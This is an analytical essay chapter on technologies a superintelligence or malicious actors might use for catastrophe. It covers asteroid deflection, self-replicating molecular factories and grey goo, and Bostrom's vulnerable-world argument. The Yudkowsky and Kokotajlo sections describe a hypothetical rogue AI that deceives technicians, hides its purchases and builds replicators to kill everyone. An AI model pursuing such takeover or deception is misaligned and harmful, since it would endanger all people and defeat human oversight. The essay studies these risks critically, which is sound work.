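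The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks the danger would grow most if people settled other worlds. In *Dark Skies* (2020), his book arguing against expansion into space, he writes that asteroid bombardment is "more plausible after successful colonization than among Earth-bound states". Settlers on Mars would not suffer from a ruined climate on Earth, might come to have very different values, and would be skilled at moving asteroids. They would also be closer to the main asteroid belt and have weaker gravity to overcome when launching spacecraft. Founders Pledge accepts that settlement, whether by people or AI systems, could raise the risk, but doubts that Mars would unite against Earth. Earth's political divisions might continue in space, and an attacker might want to capture Earth's resources intact.

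Distance would still slow an attack. Founders Pledge calculates that even an asteroid moving at 240,000 miles an hour would take more than 24 days to travel the average distance between Mars and the Earth. A civilisation that could accelerate large asteroids to such speeds could probably also build powerful lasers, which would strike within minutes and could be reused. Superintelligence would therefore make asteroids easier to aim, but it would also give most attackers better weapons.

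Deudney proposes that an international consortium of spacefaring countries carry out any deflection. Founders Pledge doubts that work on asteroid weapons alone is worth funding now, but suggests that countries could share the exact paths of the asteroids they move and keep mining operations at a minimum distance from the Earth. Astronomers could then use telescopes to check each asteroid against its declared path. Any departure would be a reason to investigate while there was still time to push the asteroid back.

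## Molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines

Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build objects with very small machines that put molecules in place. Chemists normally mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random until they react. A molecular factory would instead hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot, let it bond there, and repeat with the next. If this worked for enough kinds of molecule, the factory could make a wide range of products, including more factories, from cheap raw materials.

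In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories that could build smaller factories, down to the scale of atoms. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, developed the idea in two books. *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced general readers to the *assembler*, a machine that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis, analysed the physics of a factory that could fit on a desk. Drexler has stressed that the two books describe different capabilities, according to notes published by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015).

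Writers on superintelligence ascribe molecular manufacturing to it more often than any other power, because it would let an AI turn designs into objects with very little industry. Overpowering a hurricane would take power stations and diverting a large asteroid would take a space programme, but an AI with a molecular factory could make whatever equipment it had designed. Something of the kind is physically possible, since a bacterium in good conditions copies itself in about 20 minutes.

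### The arithmetic of replication

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second, and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Each copy would then copy itself too, so the number of replicators would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion of them.

Growing from a trillionth of a gram, roughly the mass of a bacterium, to a trillion tonnes means multiplying by 10³⁰, which is ten successive thousandfold increases. Each takes about ten doublings, so the total is about 100 doublings, or 28 hours at about 17 minutes per doubling.

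| Doublings | Time at 1,000 seconds each | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A trillionth of a gram |
| 50 | 14 hours | 1.1 kilograms |
| 70 | 19 hours | 1,200 tonnes |
| 80 | 22 hours | 1.2 million tonnes |
| 90 | 25 hours | 1.2 billion tonnes |
| 100 | 28 hours | 1.3 trillion tonnes |

The total mass would take half the time to reach about a kilogram. A trillion tonnes is also close to the amount of carbon in all living things, which Freitas (2000) estimated at 1.1 trillion tonnes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Recent estimates are about half as large, but using them shortens the time by only one doubling, or 17 minutes. The total time therefore depends far more on the doubling time than on the size of the biosphere.

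The same arithmetic applies to bacteria. A population that started from one bacterium and doubled every 20 minutes would weigh a trillion tonnes after 33 hours. This never happens because bacteria run out of food, get too hot or cold, or get eaten. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could escape these limits and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the *grey goo* problem. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the concern to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

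### Energy and waste heat

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, studied the physical limits on the grey goo scenario. He found that rocks contain too little usable energy to power replicators, so they would have to get it from plants, animals and microbes. Some elements would also be scarce. Early designs needed a much higher proportion of sulphur than living things or the Earth's crust contain. Waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, enough on its own to stretch 28 hours of copying to nearly seven weeks.

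Heat is a stricter limit. Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it releases energy, and the Earth can lose this energy only by radiating it to space. Freitas calculated the shortest time *t* in which replicators could complete their last doubling without raising the average surface temperature above *T*:

*t* = *E* ÷ (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *S*)

*E* is the heat released in the last doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* is how well the surface radiates (he used 0.97), *σ* is a physical constant and *S* is the incoming sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The expression in brackets is the extra heat the planet can shed at temperature *T*. Without replicators, the Earth in this simple model settles at 281 kelvin. At 285 kelvin, four degrees warmer, it sheds an extra 10¹⁶ watts.

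Freitas calculated *E* from Drexler's estimate that making carbon-rich products by ordinary methods takes 100 million joules per kilogram. Multiplying this by the 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter gives 5 × 10²³ joules. Dividing that by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which he rounded to 20 months.

That is probably too long. By Freitas's own figures, burning every living thing would release only about 10²³ joules, so replicators that lived on biomass could not release five times as much. The smaller figure gives about four months. But 28 hours is still impossible. If the last doubling took 1,000 seconds, the heat from burning even half of all biomass would raise the surface above 1,000 kelvin in this model, and wood can catch fire at about 500.

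Freitas's argument would be weaker if replicators could use much more efficient chemistry. Drexler thought that nearly reversible processes might in theory waste only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, so little that heat would hardly slow the replicators down. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and doubted that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would come close. A superintelligent designer might do better, so his assumption about efficiency is the least secure part of his case.

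He also concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect the replicators early. An extra 10¹⁶ watts is about 20 watts per square metre, some five times the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and satellites would almost certainly detect it. But the heat would be detectable only once the replicators were numerous. In one of his examples, they copy themselves every 100 seconds until they total 50 million tonnes, when waste heat slows them down. By his growth formula, they would reach that mass in under two hours. The remaining growth takes about seven months. Defenders would have months to act, but unless they were sampling air, soil and water for the machines themselves, they would not detect them until after the rapid early growth.

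Freitas and Merkle thought effective countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that a defence powerful enough to stop replicators might itself attack the biosphere.

Freitas thought it highly unlikely that anyone would make such replicators by accident, because designing a machine that could consume the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort. If he was right, grey goo is mainly a problem of misuse.

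### Factories and weapons

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that useful factories would not need free-living replicators. Machines fixed inside a factory could build the parts of another factory without being able to move about, feed on natural materials or evolve. They wanted a ban on building anything like a dangerous replicator, but considered deliberate weapons a greater danger, because weapons would be easier to make and governments would have more reason to fund them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the factory systems simpler and more efficient than self-replicating ones. He had come to think that the fear of grey goo had done harm, and complained that the hysteria had diverted attention from strategic competition.

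According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, a desktop factory would need a supply of simple molecules such as natural gas, electric power and cooling. If manufacturing took 100 million joules per kilogram, a one-kilogram factory that made its own mass in 1,000 seconds would give off 100 kilowatts of heat, as much as 50 domestic heaters. But making 1,000 tonnes of products would take only 28 gigawatt-hours, a little more than a large nuclear reactor generates in a day. Waste heat would therefore hardly hinder equipping an army, although it is a serious obstacle to consuming the biosphere.

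It would also be hard to limit the number of owners. Governments control dangerous equipment partly by controlling the few plants that can make it. A molecular factory able to make another would weaken this control, and one stolen factory could become about a thousand after ten rounds of doubling. Makers could build in locks or make the factory depend on a component it could not produce. These measures would work only as long as every maker used them and nobody got around them.

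Drexler concluded that the United States and its allies had to develop the technology first. Freitas and Merkle likewise argued that attempts to block research would fail, and would mostly slow the responsible groups who might develop defences. Both arguments resemble von Neumann's doubts about bans, but they assume that the first country to succeed would use its lead well, and they give its rivals a reason to speed up their own work.

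### Smalley against Drexler

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction, but fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach.

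Drexler and Smalley debated the matter in letters to *Chemical & Engineering News*, which Rudy Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed the fingers Smalley objected to. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine has to position only the molecule. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, also work without fingers.

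Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things, he added, cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He challenged Drexler to identify any chemistry he had in mind that was as precise as that of enzymes but worked without water.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring the molecules together, and exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He expected suitable reactions to run about a million times a second, as reliably as switching operations in a computer. Smalley thought this was a fantasy. He wrote that two molecules pushed together will react, but usually not in the way anyone wants, and that only "a very, very short list" of reactions could work reliably this way.

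Smalley was wrong that positioning requires fingers, and Drexler was right that molecular manufacturing broke no known physical law. But showing that one reaction is possible does not show that thousands of different reactions will work in sequence with hardly any mistakes. Only experiments could show how many reactions would work, and in 2003 almost nobody was doing those experiments.

### From diamond to silicon

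Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to build a working factory out of diamond and similar materials. According to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), the group planned to have mass assembly by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, wrote that as far as they could tell, every publication on the group's list was theoretical.

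One of the group's papers simulated a tool meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. One version of the tool pulled the atoms away again four times out of five, and another did so every time. In a later simulation by the group, the first version always worked.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a critic of Drexler's ideas, led the only team that tried the experiments. The team had a few poor images after ten months of work on diamond. Diamond surfaces are hard to prepare, and a microscope tip that loses its shape against one takes a long time to repair. The team had more success with silicon, which it used to make a tiny mechanical switch. titotal concluded that the field was fairly dead and guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they were possible at all.

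Experiments in 2026 by CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, have partly overtaken that account. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The company's instrument, which Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) presented in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, instead moves a flat silicon chip over upright molecules. Each molecule serves both as a tip for making images and as a tool that can add atoms to the chip or remove them.

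Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, pressed such tools against bare silicon. In 107 of 197 attempts under one set of conditions, the tool left a pair of carbon atoms behind. The main other outcome was that it removed a silicon atom. Because the results were so uncertain, the team could plan only structures that took about five steps to build. The team then changed one atom in the tool's core, along with its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

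Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, had better results adding atoms. They covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the spots where they wanted carbon. They placed 18 carbon atoms, in nine pairs, in the shape of an X. They also added carbon to carbon already on the surface, building two four-atom chains side by side. The four steps in building the chains succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole sequence should work about 70 per cent of the time.

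Allis (2026), one of the company's principal scientists, claims in announcing his chapter in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* that the company has settled a debate of more than three decades about feasibility. The claim is only partly justified. The experiments show that a machine can make and break chosen bonds by position and mechanical force, in a vacuum and without enzymes, which Smalley had doubted, but they don't show that his list is long. The team worked on one kind of surface, with single-use tools that chemists had made in the usual way, and Cowie and colleagues kept everything at four degrees above absolute zero.

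These experiments are still very far from producing a replicator. Even with a 97 per cent success rate per step, a hundred steps in a row would all succeed only about one time in 20, although Blue and colleagues could sometimes correct a mistake by removing a stray atom. Freitas estimated that the simplest replicator would contain about 70 million atoms. Placing them in pairs at one pair a second, much faster than in these experiments, would take more than a year. To make a copy in 1,000 seconds, a machine would have to place 35,000 pairs a second.

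### Nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's argument about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did the most to connect this technology with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds. Human industry would be too slow for such a mind, he argued, so it would look for faster tools. He suggested that commercial laboratories might unwittingly supply its first crude molecular machines, which would then build better ones.

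He returned to the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. His example was "diamondoid bacteria", machines that would multiply using sunlight and elements in the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. titotal found no scientific use of the phrase, and Yudkowsky has since mostly spoken of "covalently bonded" bacteria. His underlying point is that weak forces hold much of a living cell together, so machines with stronger bonds throughout could be tougher than anything that evolved.

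Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that acts against people's wishes, but a person could direct a molecular factory to the same end. The important question for misuse is therefore how soon such a factory could exist. Past forecasts have been too early. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010, and Drexler had earlier given a rough date of 2015.

### Calculation in place of experiment

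Human researchers have taken decades to place a few carbon atoms. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI must go much further in a short time, which is plausible only if it could work out most of the answers without testing them.

The laws that govern chemistry are known, but the computing needed to solve their equations exactly grows very rapidly with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations. The running time of one of the most trusted methods rises with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take 128 times as long. Faster methods can handle bigger systems but make larger errors, and a small error can reverse a prediction about which of two bonds will break.

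In the Canadian experiments, for example, whether the first tool left its carbon behind depended partly on two bonds, with calculated strengths of 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts. The difference of 0.029 is smaller than the error of about 0.04 that chemists usually accept in an accurate calculation. Blue and colleagues wrote that such a small difference, together with the limits of their model, made the outcome hard to predict. But they also calculated that a different atom in the tool would form a much stronger bond, and the new tool did what they had hoped.

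A better method of calculation would therefore save many experiments, and a superintelligent system might well find one. The strongest precedent is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that in 2020 learned to predict the shapes of most single proteins about as well as laboratories could measure them. Yudkowsky had expected AI to solve that problem when many scientists thought it was decades away. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures determined by experiment over half a century, and no comparable collection exists for reactions between molecular tools and surfaces.

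Calculation also helps little with problems that nobody knows to include. Moriarty's team failed on diamond because it could not prepare tips and surfaces well enough to see what it was doing, and none of the simulations of carbon placement had dealt with this preparation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to titotal that the pace of human science was irrelevant. He asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, and guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful molecular factory, though only 5 per cent that it would be diamond-like. titotal thought that such a group would probably fail because experiments would hold it back. If it relied on people in laboratories, it would move at their pace, and an automated laboratory would itself take years to build. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation working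 for them could build such a laboratory in a year or two, though both admitted that they were guessing.

The dispute is largely about how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence. If the work took 1,000 rounds of a week each, it would last 19 years, however fast the AI thought between them. If better theory cut this to 100 rounds, it would take about two years, and if automation also cut each round to a day, it would take a little more than three months. Nobody knows which of these estimates is closest. Adding laboratories would speed up only the experiments that don't depend on each other's results.

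Kokotajlo's assumption of an obedient nation fits misuse better than it fits a rogue AI. An AI in hiding would have to disguise every purchase and deceive every technician. A government that wanted molecular weapons could give its AI systems laboratories, staff and money, and describe the programme as medical or industrial research. Other countries might notice a large programme, but from outside it would look much like a civilian one. A small group would have none of these advantages until somebody else had built a factory it could steal or copy.

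### Would another route do?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that people can foresee the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence without foreseeing how it would happen. A beginner who plays a chess champion, for example, can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the champion will make. Yudkowsky and Soares tell one detailed story of an AI destroying humanity, but stress that the real events would differ. On this view, showing that molecular factories are impractical does little to rule out catastrophe, because the AI would find another way.

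This is right, within limits. Suppose there were ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one worked would be 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and ruling one out would lower it only to 61 per cent. RAND's researchers, for instance, could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens, which would not require diamond-based machines. Bostrom's argument about devastating inventions also allows for routes that nobody has thought of yet.

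But the routes are not independent. If molecular factories are hard to build only because diamond is an awkward material, that is no evidence that other weapons are hard to build. But if the difficulty is that new technology takes thousands of experiments and a good deal of equipment, most of the alternatives will be hard too. In the example, halving the chance of every route would lower the total from 65 per cent to 40. The existence of other routes is therefore a much better reply to doubts about diamond than to doubts that experiments can be skipped.

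A related weakness of the comparison with chess is that an inventor has to discover how real materials behave, through tests that each take time, while a chess program knows all the rules and can practise against itself millions of times in software. Even in chess, the result depends on resources as well as skill, since a champion can lose to an ordinary player after giving up enough pieces at the start.

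The route an attacker chooses also affects how much warning people would get. Molecular factories are central to Yudkowsky's scenario because they might let an attacker go from a design to worldwide destruction before anyone noticed. Most alternatives would need time, many helpers or large industrial plants, which would give others a chance to discover and stop the attempt.

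## Bostrom's argument that some inventions would devastate civilisation by default

Weather control, climate damage, asteroid deflection and molecular factories face obstacles that people can examine in advance, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about inventions nobody has thought of yet, some of which might face hardly any. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one mostly through luck rather than care or wise policy.

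### Easy nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and these are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

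In that world Szilard cannot keep the secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs wonder what it is hiding, and some work it out. Scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own. Taking away the materials also fails, because old window panes are everywhere and no civilisation can do without metal. In the better of Bostrom's two outcomes, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live with informers and police raids. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build another bomb, and the knowledge remains a threat to whatever society comes next.

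Nobody could have ruled this out in 1933. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. The weapons are scarce because the material is hard to make, not because the energy is expensive.

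### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
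- *Limited global governance.* There is no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people, more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He chose a threshold well short of extinction because preventing a catastrophe of that size would already justify measures that most people would otherwise reject.

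Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Toby Ord estimated a similar risk in *The Precipice*. He put the chance that some unforeseen man-made risk will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 30, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. Spread evenly, that is roughly one in 3,000 a year. His estimate is a personal judgement, since there can be no record of dangers that nobody has foreseen. It also covers only catastrophes that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, while Bostrom's hypothesis includes disasters that might not, such as one that killed 15 per cent of people.

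### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes vulnerabilities by who would do the damage and why.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | Individuals or small groups who want destruction |
| 2a | A safe first strike | Powerful states with strong reasons to attack |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people, each of whom gains by doing slight harm |
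| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | People who wrongly believe that a technology is safe |

Types 1 and 2a involve misuse. Type 2b is a problem of ordinary incentives. Bostrom guesses that saving as little as 1 per cent of their income might tempt half the world's people to do something that would ruin civilisation if that many did it. Type 0 is an accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

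Whether a weapon creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much it destroys. Suppose five moderately skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year of work. Most cities would probably survive, though a rich terrorist group would be more dangerous than now. If the same effort produced a disease that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

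Steering a storm by force or moving a large asteroid would take the resources of a state, so either power could create at most a Type 2a vulnerability. Molecular manufacturing might begin as a Type 2a vulnerability and become Type 1 once a stolen factory could copy itself.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose *N* people or groups can carry out an attack, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that a particular one refrains is 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that all refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the table, *p* is one in a million.

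| Actors able to attack | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Average number of attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% | 10 |

People are equally violent in every row of the table, so the risk grows only because more of them have the means to cause devastation. Even with a thousand actors, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century.

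Bostrom gives this reasoning in words, without a formula. His "one in a million" refers to a share of people, not a yearly chance. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment could deter, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide.

### What the formula assumes

The actors may not be independent. If attacks took teams of ten, ten million people would make at most a million teams, and at the same *p* per team the yearly chance would be 63 per cent. A war or a shared ideology could also prompt many people to attack at once, which would make years without attacks more common but the other years worse. Imitation would have a similar effect. Bostrom expects that once somebody had destroyed a city with an easy bomb, many more people would think of doing it.

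*p* also varies from person to person, which matters little if the average is known, because using the average for everyone gives nearly the same answer. But nobody has measured the average for an act that hardly anyone has ever been able to commit. Suppose the average is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. With ten million actors, an attack is almost certain in the first case and has a 1 per cent chance in the second, so the overall chance is about 50 per cent. Putting the midpoint of the two values into the formula would instead give over 99 per cent, making the danger look much better known than it is.

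It also treats every attempt as a success. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, ten million actors would produce a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success a year. Defences would lower this further, but to bring the risk from ten million actors down to the risk from a thousand, 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts would have to fail through incompetence or be stopped by defences.

An attack would not necessarily devastate civilisation. Ten attacks a year that each killed a million people would take more than a century to reach Bostrom's 1.2 billion deaths, although the world economy would probably collapse much sooner. A single release of a disease that killed a billion people would nearly reach that figure. The near-certainty in the last row of the table therefore supports his conclusion only for weapons that are very destructive or that very many people would use.

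Making people less violent could lower *p*, but Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He assumes that a newly discovered weapon is about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation then ranges over about four powers of ten. Halving the residual makes a difference only if that number falls between the old size of the residual and the new one. That gap is about 0.3 of a power of ten, or roughly 7.5 per cent of the range.

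### Motive and ability

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and that the same person has rarely had both. Someone who can make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose. A person who wants to kill strangers at random seldom has the patience or discipline for that training. Amodei fears that AI could give the ability to people who have only the motive.

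If he is right, AI would raise *N* and *p* together. If 30,000 trained specialists could carry out an attack, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be 0.3 per cent. If AI then gave the same ability to 300,000 people from the general population, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the risk would rise to about 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a safe record among experts is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had an expert's skills.

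Technical training has never guaranteed restraint. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army, posted the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists and had plenty of money, yet it killed far fewer people than it had hoped. The cult's failure suggests that mass killing requires practical skill, equipment and organisation as well as knowledge, and that good advice from an AI system would supply only part of this. AI developers try to limit how many people gain this ability with safeguards such as refusals and monitoring, but these work only on systems the developers still control.

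### Is destruction getting easier?

In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computers. Many people in the technology industry say they can, and this trend makes Bostrom's argument feel urgent, but Hanson had seen no data series showing it for any of these. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had compared weapons using an index of lethality. Sandberg found that lethality rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

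This is good evidence that the danger has not been growing steadily, but weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose argument needs only one exception. A chart of the deadliest weapons up to 1944 would have given no hint of Hiroshima. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that cost per death is also a poor guide to what a thief could do, because a thief does not pay for the research or the factory. The same would apply to someone who stole an AI system.

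Hanson's other objection is that reasoning from unlikely disasters may lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every extreme story that calls for more government, there may be another that calls for less, and it is very hard to weigh them. He suggests looking at how badly policymakers handled extreme predictions about nanotechnology.

### Can anyone see what is in the urn?

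Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make ruin nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He had believed this for most of his life, along with the principle that society should pursue basic science as fast as it can and restrict only the obviously harmful applications. Taking Bostrom seriously has led him to doubt whether that principle can hold for ever.

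One reason for optimism is that if there were an easy way to set off a chain reaction that destroyed the planet, it should have happened by chance in the Earth's long history. Nielsen replies that even over billions of years, chance processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the material can go straight to the promising ones. He gives the example of a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and a native scientist would find the idea of a burning world absurd. But someone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight, and the heat would release more oxygen from the air to feed the flames.

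A superintelligence would be good at directed search, so it could find in a few years a dangerous possibility that physics already allows but that people might have missed for centuries. Nielsen's imaginary planet does not show whether any such possibilities exist on Earth.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look more random than it is. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map possible technologies and the links between them in advance, and mark the dangerous regions. He says a driver who knows nothing about engines may think a breakdown hopeless, while a mechanic with a good mental picture of the car can usually find the fault. Bostrom partly agrees, suggesting that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour. He recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.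 For example, he would discourage cheaper ways to enrich uranium and forms of geoengineering that would let individuals change the climate.

A map would help most with technologies close to existing ones, where specialists can already guess what comes next. Its weakness is Szilard's problem, because marking a black ball on the map shows others where to look. Nielsen adds that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found the companies that now lead the field. He would prefer to change the financial incentives. Markets supply too little safety because most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, and he suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax.

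### When striking first makes sense

The actors in a Type 2a vulnerability may be few and sane. The Cold War arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe the two sides became less likely to attack once each was sure it could strike back, chiefly with missiles on submarines that the enemy could not find. He imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. In that world, whichever side attacked first would survive and destroy the other.

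Suppose a government believes that its rival will attack with probability *q*. It would lose *L* if attacked, and a smaller amount *c* if it attacked first and so prevented the rival's attack. The expected loss from waiting is *q* × *L*, so attacking first has the smaller expected loss when *q* is greater than *c*/*L*. If retaliation is certain, *c* is nearly as large as *L*, and the government would have to be almost sure of an attack before it struck first. If *c* is only a tenth of *L*, any probability above 10 per cent is enough. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which raises its own estimate of *q*.

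Deterrence depends as much on what governments believe as on what is true. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for part of the Cold War the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number. The submarines were a less secure deterrent than most people thought, but they still had a calming effect.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI could produce this kind of change. Their examples are systems that reveal submarines, systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to block a retaliatory strike. They distinguish a *strategic monopoly*, which would leave every rival at one country's mercy, from weapons that would give a country wide superiority but leave nuclear deterrence intact. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might gain such a monopoly because it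 could speed up all its later military research.

Rivals might not wait for that to happen. After the Second World War the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the pressure to act came from a weapon the rival did not yet have. An AI data centre could likewise become a target years before it produced any weapon.

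### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this pressure might keep the peace. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop it whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They could begin with spying, then covertly tamper with the AI's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and as a last resort fire missiles. No state would try, because it would expect its rivals to respond this way.

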